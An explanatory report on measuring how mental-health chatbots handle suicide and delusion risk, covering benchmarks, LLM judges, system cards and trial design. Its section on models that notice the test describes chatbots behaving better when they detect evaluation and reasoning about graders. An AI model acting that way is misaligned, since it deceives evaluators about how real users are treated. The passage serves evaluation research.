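Paech's *Spiral-Bench* uses a judge to look for four protective behaviours, such as pushback, and five risky ones, such as reinforcing delusions and claiming to be conscious. The software then averages how often and how strongly each occurs. The simulated user is unusually easy to influence, so the results are less informative about how a chatbot handles someone who argues or refuses help.

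Averages can also hide when in a conversation a chatbot suggests help. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* used 14 of the Spiral-Bench prompts to test GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app. Both suggested help about equally often, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked on turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is more useful to someone whose condition is getting worse.

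### The app and the programming interface

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets their software send messages directly to the model. This is much faster than typing into an app. But the app may add its own instructions and filters, so its users may get different replies from the ones researchers see.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit published in April 2026, compared 28 conversations run through the API with 28 in the ChatGPT app, each 20 turns long. Research assistants copied every message in the app conversations across by hand. The audit used API versions that OpenAI offers specifically for evaluating the models in ChatGPT.

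GPT-4o's replies contained nearly twice as much risky behaviour through the API as in the app, and the app suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. Testers can't correct an API score with a simple adjustment because they don't know in advance whether a model will do better or worse in the app.

The API results also changed over time. In Spiral-Bench's tests from August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much risky behaviour as protective behaviour. In early October, the audit found roughly the reverse under the same model name. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to handle distress better, which may explain the change. So a test result can be out of date within weeks, even if the model name stays the same.

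The audit covered only two models, and its temporary chats in the app had no saved memories. Still, differences this large are a good reason to repeat part of any API test in the finished app. An operator can run thousands of conversations through the API to find weaknesses, then try the worst of them by hand in the app, which is also the only place to check whether a warning appears or a handoff connects.

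### Checking the judge against clinicians

These tests produce too many replies for clinicians to read, so an LLM judge scores most of them. To check the judge, clinicians independently score a sample without knowing which chatbot wrote the replies. The testers first compare the clinicians' scores with one another, because if the clinicians can't agree, there is no clear standard for the judge to match. They then compare the judge's scores with the clinicians' scores.

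Bentley and colleagues did this with an earlier version of VERA-MH. Three of six clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations in the five areas, which allowed 1,350 comparisons between pairs of ratings. The pairs disagreed in 229 cases, or 17%. Some agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Random pairs of ratings would have disagreed about 72% of the time, given how often the clinicians used each rating. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.17/0.72, or about 0.77 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

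With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha against the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. The other three judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A judge can agree with the consensus more than individual clinicians agree with each other, because a majority vote removes some of the clinicians' individual errors.

An overall alpha can hide the most important errors. The four judges each missed 15–23% of the cases where the consensus was that a chatbot's behaviour had high potential for harm. In more than a quarter of the disagreements between clinicians, one saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm.

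Each judge model rated very consistently across five runs (alphas of 0.92 to 0.98), so one that misses a veiled threat once will probably miss it every time. Bentley and colleagues advise against using a single model to judge itself and suggest pooling several judges. GPT-4o agreed with clinicians most when rating its own replies (0.92), but those replies may have been easier to rate, since the clinicians also agreed with one another most about them.

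Other studies report a correlation, which shows whether two graders' scores rise and fall together. It can be perfect even if one grader is consistently harsher. In the ChatGPT audit, the correlation between the two human graders was only 0.41 for individual turns, and each agreed more closely with the LLM judge than with the other human. The main findings were the same whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

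Measuring recovery requires a particularly accurate judge. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of good replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, a chatbot that gives ten good replies after recovering has a 40% chance of appearing to relapse. A clinician should therefore check every apparent relapse and a sample of apparent successes.

Clinicians should also check the test conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a benchmark in which experts rate the scenarios and simulated conversations as well as the judge's verdicts. Even then, agreement between clinicians and a judge can show that they apply the rubric the same way, but not that following the rubric keeps people safer.

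### What recent system cards report

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, appeared on 1 September. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. The table includes results from two earlier Claude cards.

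| Developer | Model and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Some replies about suicide and self-harm got worse; new instructions in the Claude app largely dealt with this |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | About as safe as Opus 4.8 over several turns, but some replies were longer and more detailed than desirable |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | About as safe as Mythos 5 over several turns, but somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single harmful requests |
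| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, including where danger emerges from the wider context |

Only the June result is specifically about suicide and self-harm. The others combine several kinds of harmful request, so an improvement could come mostly from questions about weapons, for example. All of the results also predate the latest Claude models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November.

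The Claude results show how much an app's instructions can matter. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without them to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. This can reveal weaknesses the instructions would hide, but it doesn't show how the model behaves in the app. A company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model through the API may not have those instructions, so it can't assume that Anthropic's fix protects its users.

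A test of severity limits has to check whether the chatbot did something protective, as well as whether it avoided doing harm. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score on messages expressing an intention to self-harm had risen from 87.4% to 93.3% after an update. OpenAI calls this measure "not_unsafe" because it checks only that a reply contains nothing the company's policies forbid, so a bland reply that ignores a suicide plan might pass.

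### Models that notice the test

A chatbot may behave more carefully if it detects that it is being tested. Simulated conversations contain many clues, such as repetitive wording or a crisis that develops at a predictable pace. Clinicians rated how realistically VERA-MH's simulated users communicated, giving a median score of only 3 out of 5. A model might detect the same flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "verbalized metagaming", where a model reasons in writing about how a grader will score it. In a clarification about its alignment tests, which check for unwanted behaviour, OpenAI warned that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. The same caution applies to tests of crisis replies.

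Testers can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise one without writing about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among the company's most capable models at controlling what appears in their reasoning.

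Suppose a chatbot mentions that it might be in a test in 30% of conversations, and passes 95% of those but only 80% of the rest. Its overall score is 84.5%, but 80% may be a better guide to how it treats real users. The 80% figure could still be too high if the chatbot recognised some of the other tests without saying so, or too low if the conversations that looked like tests were easier.

A more reliable check is to vary how much a conversation looks like a test while keeping the danger the same. Testers could give the chatbot one version with a plausible history and natural typing errors, and another with stilted messages. If the chatbot protects the user more often in the stilted version, the operator should base its release decision on the results from the realistic one.

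## Measuring whether harm becomes less severe in real use

A chatbot that does well in tests may still do little to limit harm in real use. *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Devices When Used* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, describes the same problem with car safety devices, which have a history of doing worse on the road than in the laboratory. Engineers tend to test a device at the crash severities it was designed for, but many people die in crashes that are too violent for any device to help or too unusual to reproduce in a laboratory.

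The benefit also depends on how many people use the device. Suppose a handoff halves suicide attempts among users who accept it, but only 20% accept. It then prevents about 10% of attempts overall, if those who accept and those who refuse start at the same risk. Evans calls the 50% reduction "when-used effectiveness" and the 10% reduction "field effectiveness". An operator that measures only field effectiveness can't tell whether the handoff doesn't work or people don't want it.

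### Why average severity misleads

As the earlier example of a filter showed, preventing only the milder cases raises average severity. The average can also fall when nobody is better off. In this invented example, a mild incident scores 1 and a severe one scores 10:

| | Mild | Severe | Total harm | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 900 | 100 | 1,900 | 1.9 |
| The operator prevents 600 mild incidents | 300 | 100 | 1,300 | 3.25 |
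| The operator instead detects 1,000 more mild incidents | 1,900 | 100 | 2,900 | 1.45 |

In the last row, the extra incidents were already happening, but the operator has only now started counting them. Counting them lowers average severity and makes total harm appear to have grown.

An operator should therefore report total harm, counted with the same detector throughout. It should also report how severe the outcomes were for people after they reached the same level of risk, such as stating a suicide plan for the first time.

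Reducing the severity of harm can also increase the number of less severe cases. Evans points out that if a device prevents 40 of 100 deaths, most of the 40 survivors will still have injuries, many of them serious. A chatbot that gets an ambulance to someone in time may turn a death into a survived suicide attempt, which would look like a failure to anyone counting only survived attempts.

### What a severity scale would need

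Road researchers rate injuries rather than crashes, using the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable), mainly by its threat to life. Many crash victims have several injuries, so in 1974 Baker, Haddon and colleagues proposed the Injury Severity Score. To calculate it, researchers take the grade of the worst injury in each of the three most badly injured parts of the body, square the grades and add them up. Someone with a grade 4 chest injury, a grade 3 leg injury and a grade 2 face injury scores 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. Squaring gives the worst injury more weight, so a single grade 5 injury (25) counts for more than two of grade 3 (18).

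A chatbot scale would similarly have to rate what happened to the person, not how alarming the conversation was. It might look like this:

| Level | Self-harm | Delusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No further signs of risk | Doubts or drops the belief |
| 1 | Suicidal thoughts return | Keeps the belief but lives normally |
| 2 | Makes a plan or preparations | Stops sleeping, working or seeing friends |
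| 3 | Attempts suicide or needs treatment for an injury | Acts dangerously on the belief or needs hospital care |
| 4 | Dies or has a lasting disability | Dies or has a lasting disability |

Clinicians would need to rate each case without knowing which safety measure the person had received. Outcomes should also cover the same period after detection for everyone, such as 30 days, because a longer period leaves more time for something to go wrong.

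Someone still has to decide how much worse each level is than the one below. If a severe incident in the earlier example scored 50 instead of 10, preventing 600 mild incidents would cut total harm by 10% rather than 32%. Operators should publish the number of people at each level so that others can apply their own weights.

### Randomising when the detector flags someone

The best way to compare severity from a fixed starting point is to randomise people when they reach it. As soon as the detector flags a user, software randomly assigns them to the existing response or a new one. The two groups then differ in risk only by chance, so a clear difference in what happens next is likely to be caused by the new response.

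Randomising users before the detector flags anyone, then comparing only the flagged users, can give the wrong answer. Suppose a new version of a chatbot asks more users whether they are thinking of suicide. More people will disclose such thoughts, including many at fairly low risk, so the new version's flagged users will do better on average even if the question helps nobody.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulated conversations. The conversations were paired, one with a safety system and one without, and each pair shared exactly the same history up to the first confirmed escalation. A trial with real people can't make two histories identical, but randomisation balances them between groups on average.

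The operator should assign each person to a group once and keep them there, as Hopfgartner and colleagues did with Norwegian gamblers. It also has to count everyone in their assigned group, including those who refuse the handoff or close the app during a break. If it left those people out, it would be comparing everyone in one group with only the more cooperative people in the other.

In a small trial, most of the people in greatest danger could end up in one group by chance. To avoid this, *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* randomised people with a specific plan and intent separately from the rest.

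### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is the share of people who have the bad outcome with the existing response and *p*₂ is the share with the new one. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a response that makes no difference would appear to make one in 5% of trials. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size.

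For a response that reduces the outcome by a fifth, the formula gives:

| With the existing response | With the new response | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | About 3,200 |
| 1% | 0.8% | About 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | About 352,000 |

Smaller effects take far more people to detect. A fall from 10% to 9%, for example, would require about 13,500 people per group. According to *Looking to the Future*, suicide is so rare that almost all clinical trials have been too small to detect a change in suicide deaths, and at best they have used suicide attempts as their main outcome.

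False alarms also increase the number of people a trial needs. In the earlier example of a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, only 12% of flagged users were at risk. If 10% of the at-risk users would have the outcome and nobody else would, the rate among all flagged users is 1.2%. The trial then needs about 29,000 people per group, instead of the 3,200 it would need if every flagged user were at risk. A second check to remove false alarms before randomisation would make the trial smaller.

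Randomising every user would be much less efficient. If only 0.15% of users are in danger and 10% of those have the outcome, the operator would have to follow about 2.4 million people in each group.

A large operator could still recruit quickly. NPR estimates that a million or more people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI could in principle fill even the 704,000 places in the largest trial within a week. The operator of a chatbot with 10 million weekly users, 0.15% of them at risk, would need about 47 weeks, even if the 15,000 at-risk users were new people each week. Both operators would find it harder to learn what happened to participants afterwards than to recruit them.

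### Clicks, return visits and other substitutes

Serious outcomes are rare and hard to trace, so researchers often measure something easier, such as clicks on a helpline link, which are immediate, common and free to record. But a message that gets more clicks can lead fewer people to a counsellor. Suppose one message gets 30% of users to click and half of those reach a counsellor, while a pushier message gets 40% to click and 30% of those reach one. The first message leads 15% of users to a counsellor, and the pushier one leads 12%.

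Companies often use return visits as a substitute outcome. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI improved Ash, its mental health chatbot. Software drafted new versions of Ash's instructions, clinicians reviewed them, and the company compared them on real users for about 48 hours at a time. The main measure was the share of users who came back the next day.

One candidate, "Conversational brevity", had an acceptable result on return visits and slightly fewer safety violations than the version in use. But 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, about five times the 2.72% for the version in use. The company also checked for sycophancy, so it rejected the candidate. An operator that looked only at return visits and safety violations could have released it.

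Zhu and colleagues defend the measure by noting that the app records it automatically, whereas many people don't complete surveys. They also cite research in which people who used Ash more had larger improvements in depression. However, people may keep using an app because it is already helping them, in which case getting others to return wouldn't necessarily help. For severity limits, the measure could even count a good outcome as a failure, such as when someone closes the chat, rings a sister and doesn't come back.

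A substitute measure, such as clicks, is more trustworthy if earlier trials have shown that interventions that improve it also improve the real outcome. Until such trials exist for chatbots, an operator could use clicks to discard weak designs quickly, then follow up with a random sample of users to find out whether they got help and were safer.

### What chatbot companies have published

No chatbot company appears to have published a randomised trial showing whether limiting the severity of harmful conversations helps people in danger. The closest precedent, the Koko trial, measured only reported use of crisis services.

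Slingshot AI's experiments randomised real users, but they tested ways to bring people back. Over eight rounds, the measured gains in next-day return visits add up to 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the true gain was only 13.2% (95% interval 4.4% to 22.7%), because the best of several noisy results tends to be inflated by chance. The first winner appeared to raise return visits by 5.91%, but this result was so uncertain that the adjustment reduced the estimate to 1.63%. An operator that tried several break messages and published only the best result would exaggerate that message's benefit in the same way.

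*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports on 352,649 conversations with an AI coach that the company Grow Therapy offers clients between therapy sessions. When a separate model detects serious danger, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

Reviewers found that the system was also interrupting people who described symptoms of panic. The company adjusted the thresholds, and a later evaluation found fewer needless interruptions without a loss of detection. This shows that real use can reveal faults in a detector, but it doesn't show whether a pause makes a suicidal client safer. In 61.9% of all conversations, clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end. There was no comparison group, however, and a sycophantic coach might also make people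 sound more hopeful.

Other field research measures things other than the severity of harm. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (Callahan, Tanner and colleagues, 2026) describes how people used Ebb, Headspace's chatbot, and leaves the link to clinical outcomes for future research. The independent field study in *Safety Nudges* followed 45 chatbot users and examined their awareness of risks and how they used chatbots.

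### When an operator can't randomise individuals

An operator may be unable to assign people individually, for instance because a new crisis service covers whole regions. It can then introduce the service to the regions in stages, in random order, and compare regions that have it with those still waiting. All regions eventually get the service.

Suicide researchers have used this staggered design, also called a stepped wedge, for regional programmes. *Protocol for a stepped-wedge, cluster randomized controlled trial* planned to use ambulance, emergency department and hospital records to measure suicide attempts in four Australian communities, and coroners' data to measure deaths. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* calculated that detecting a 20% fall in suicides required at least 184 a year. That trial was feasible because the province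 studied had recorded 365 in 2017, but a chatbot operator usually doesn't know how many of its users die.

Randomising groups also requires more people than randomising individuals, because members of a group tend to resemble one another. *Evaluation of the SPIRIT Integrated Suicide Prevention Programme* describes a trial in Indian schools that had to increase its sample from 2,866 to 4,557 for this reason.

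If a measure starts everywhere on one day, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which compares later outcomes with the earlier trend, as the study of deaths after the launch of 988 did. The result is more convincing if outcomes the measure shouldn't affect stay the same. Wagenaar found that the rate of front-seat deaths fell by 8.7% in the first eight American states to require seat belts, while the rates for people in the back seat and outside the car did not change. A general improvement in driving or medical care would probably have lowered all three rates.

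An operator that introduced a measure only for adults could use teenagers as a similar check. But it should avoid updating the model in the same month, because the effects of the measure and the update would be hard to separate.

### The passenger as a yardstick

Comparing people who accept a safety measure with people who refuse it can greatly overstate the measure's benefit. Evans warns that simple comparisons of belted and unbelted drivers suggested that belts prevent as many as 90% of deaths. People who wore belts also drove more carefully and had milder crashes, so some of the apparent benefit came from their driving. Users who accept a handoff probably also differ from those who refuse it, for example in how much they want to live.

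Researchers can match people on age and earlier signs of risk, but not on factors they haven't measured. Evans's double-pair method addresses this problem in car crashes by using the passenger's risk of death to show how severe the crash was, whatever kind of person was driving.

Kahane (2000), in *Fatality Reduction by Safety Belts for Front-Seat Occupants*, works through an example with American crashes from 1977 to 1985 in which the driver, the front passenger or both died. These are the cars in which the passenger was unbelted:

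| | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver unbelted | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.983 |
| Driver belted | 288 | 589 | 0.489 |

When neither wore a belt, drivers and passengers died about equally often. Belted drivers died about half as often as their unbelted passengers, so the belt reduced the driver's risk by 1 − 0.489/0.983, or 50.3%. Repeating the calculation with belted passengers gives 50.1%, which suggests that the passenger's belt use made little difference to the estimate. Evans's original study, *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*, averaged 46 such estimates and found that belts reduced deaths among drivers and front passengers by 41%, give or take 8 percentage points.

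Even this method failed once states started to fine people for not wearing a belt, because some unbelted survivors told the police they had worn one. In Kahane's example, 11 of 100 belted people die and 20 of 100 unbelted people die, so belts reduce the risk of death by 45%. If 15 of the unbelted survivors claim to have worn belts, the reduction appears to be 59%. A later NHTSA report confirmed that people were overstating their belt use and that the agency needed to correct for it. Chatbot users might similarly say they had phoned a crisis line because they thought they should have, and those who died couldn't report anything.

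Evaluators can compare users just above and just below the detector's threshold. If the software responds to risk scores of 0.80 and above, users who score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, but only the second group gets the response. A sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold would be good evidence that the response has an effect, as long as nothing else changes there. This design, called regression discontinuity, withholds nothing that users would otherwise have received. However, it shows the effect only for borderline cases, and the operator may care most about people far above the threshold.

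### Who can go without a safeguard

A randomised trial can give every suicidal user the best established response and vary only the uncertain addition, so that chance doesn't decide whether someone gets help. For example, everyone could get the crisis number and a question about their safety, and half could also be offered a live handoff. Randomisation should never determine whether someone who has taken an overdose gets an ambulance.

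Existing trials follow similar rules. *A blended face-to-face and smartphone intervention for suicide prevention*, a trial among construction workers, promised help to anyone at risk of suicide in either group. *The effectiveness of a web-based self-help intervention to reduce suicidal thoughts* gave the comparison group the programme after six weeks. A six-week wait might be acceptable for people with mild to moderate suicidal thoughts, as in that study, but not for someone who plans to end their life that night.

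Slingshot AI has a stricter policy, which forbids keeping users on instructions that the company strongly believes are worse. No group stayed on the original version throughout, so the company couldn't compare the old and new versions directly over the long term. But a strong belief can be wrong. NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) summarises a trial of two outreach programmes for patients with suicidal thoughts. Offering care management didn't reduce self-harm, and offering training in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment, increased it. Without a comparison group, the health systems might have offered the training to everyone.

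The new measure may also do more harm than the existing one. Hopfgartner and colleagues kept 60% of the gamblers in their study on the usual 90-second break in case longer breaks had unforeseen effects.

Consent is difficult to obtain in a crisis. In the Dutch helpline trial, Van der Burgt and colleagues asked website visitors for consent before the self-test, and those who declined could take the usual version. A chatbot operator could ask users on an ordinary day whether they would join safety research, then randomise only those who agreed if the detector later flagged them. Volunteers may differ from other users, but this approach is better than asking a frightened person to read a consent form. For children, a parent would normally have to agree too, which could exclude children who are at risk from their parents.

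During the trial, an independent panel should review the results at agreed points and stop the trial if one group of users is doing clearly worse. Slingshot AI's experiments could automatically return users to the previous version of Ash if the new one followed its crisis procedures less reliably. This automatic check protects users from bad replies, but it wouldn't detect a version whose replies look fine while more people come to harm.

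### Users who leave for another chatbot

A measure that drives people away can appear to make them safer. Suppose an operator tests a new response against its existing one, with 1,000 people in each group. With the existing response, everyone stays and 100 have a serious outcome. With the new one, 300 people switch to another chatbot, and serious outcomes occur in 42 of those who stay and 58 of those who leave. The total is still 100, but the operator sees a fall from 100 to 42 because it only has data on people who stay.

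Scult and colleagues acknowledge that clients could switch to a general chatbot when the coach pauses a conversation, though in their experience clients value a supervised tool that knows their situation. Companion apps have no therapist supervising them, so their users may be quicker to leave.

The operator therefore has to follow everyone it randomised, including people who delete the app. It could ask volunteers in advance for a phone number or email address and have an independent team contact them. Hospital and death records would be more complete, since they don't depend on anyone answering. But linking those records to an account requires the person's identity and consent, so an anonymous service such as the Dutch helpline can't do it.

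### Who holds the data

Chatbot operators hold the conversation records, know which measures each user received, and decide what to publish. In October 2025, OpenAI released estimates of users in distress, and Platformer hoped the company would publish updated figures within six months or a year to show whether its changes had helped. OpenAI's announcement in May 2026 included no updated figures.

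Published figures may also leave out the cases that matter most. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* describes Slingshot AI's safety data as reassuring, but notes that nobody knows how many episodes of self-harm the model missed, so the reported number is a minimum.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) mentions a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into harm to children and a European Commission study, begun in July 2026, of young people's chatbot use. The paper found no existing framework for comparing the safety of different chatbots under the same conditions.

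Outside researchers could analyse conversations inside a secure system that doesn't let them copy the text. They should publish their plan before they see the results, and the operator shouldn't be able to block publication. Even then, some users would object to strangers reading conversations from their worst moments, so researchers should see only the conversations they need.

### What an incident report should contain

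Evans could develop his method because NHTSA keeps a standard record of every fatal crash on American public roads, including where each person sat and whether they wore a seat belt. Deaths linked to chatbots usually become public through news reports or lawsuits, which overrepresent the most shocking cases.

A useful incident report would give the model version, the first sign of danger, each measure the operator took and when, and what happened to the person afterwards. Operators should also report near misses, such as a suicide attempt that a relative interrupted after an alert, because no one can tell from deaths alone which measures worked. An independent body could collect these reports from all operators and share them with names removed.

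Measuring harm in real use would also require counting the conversations in which someone was in danger, whether or not harm followed, to distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in use or reporting.
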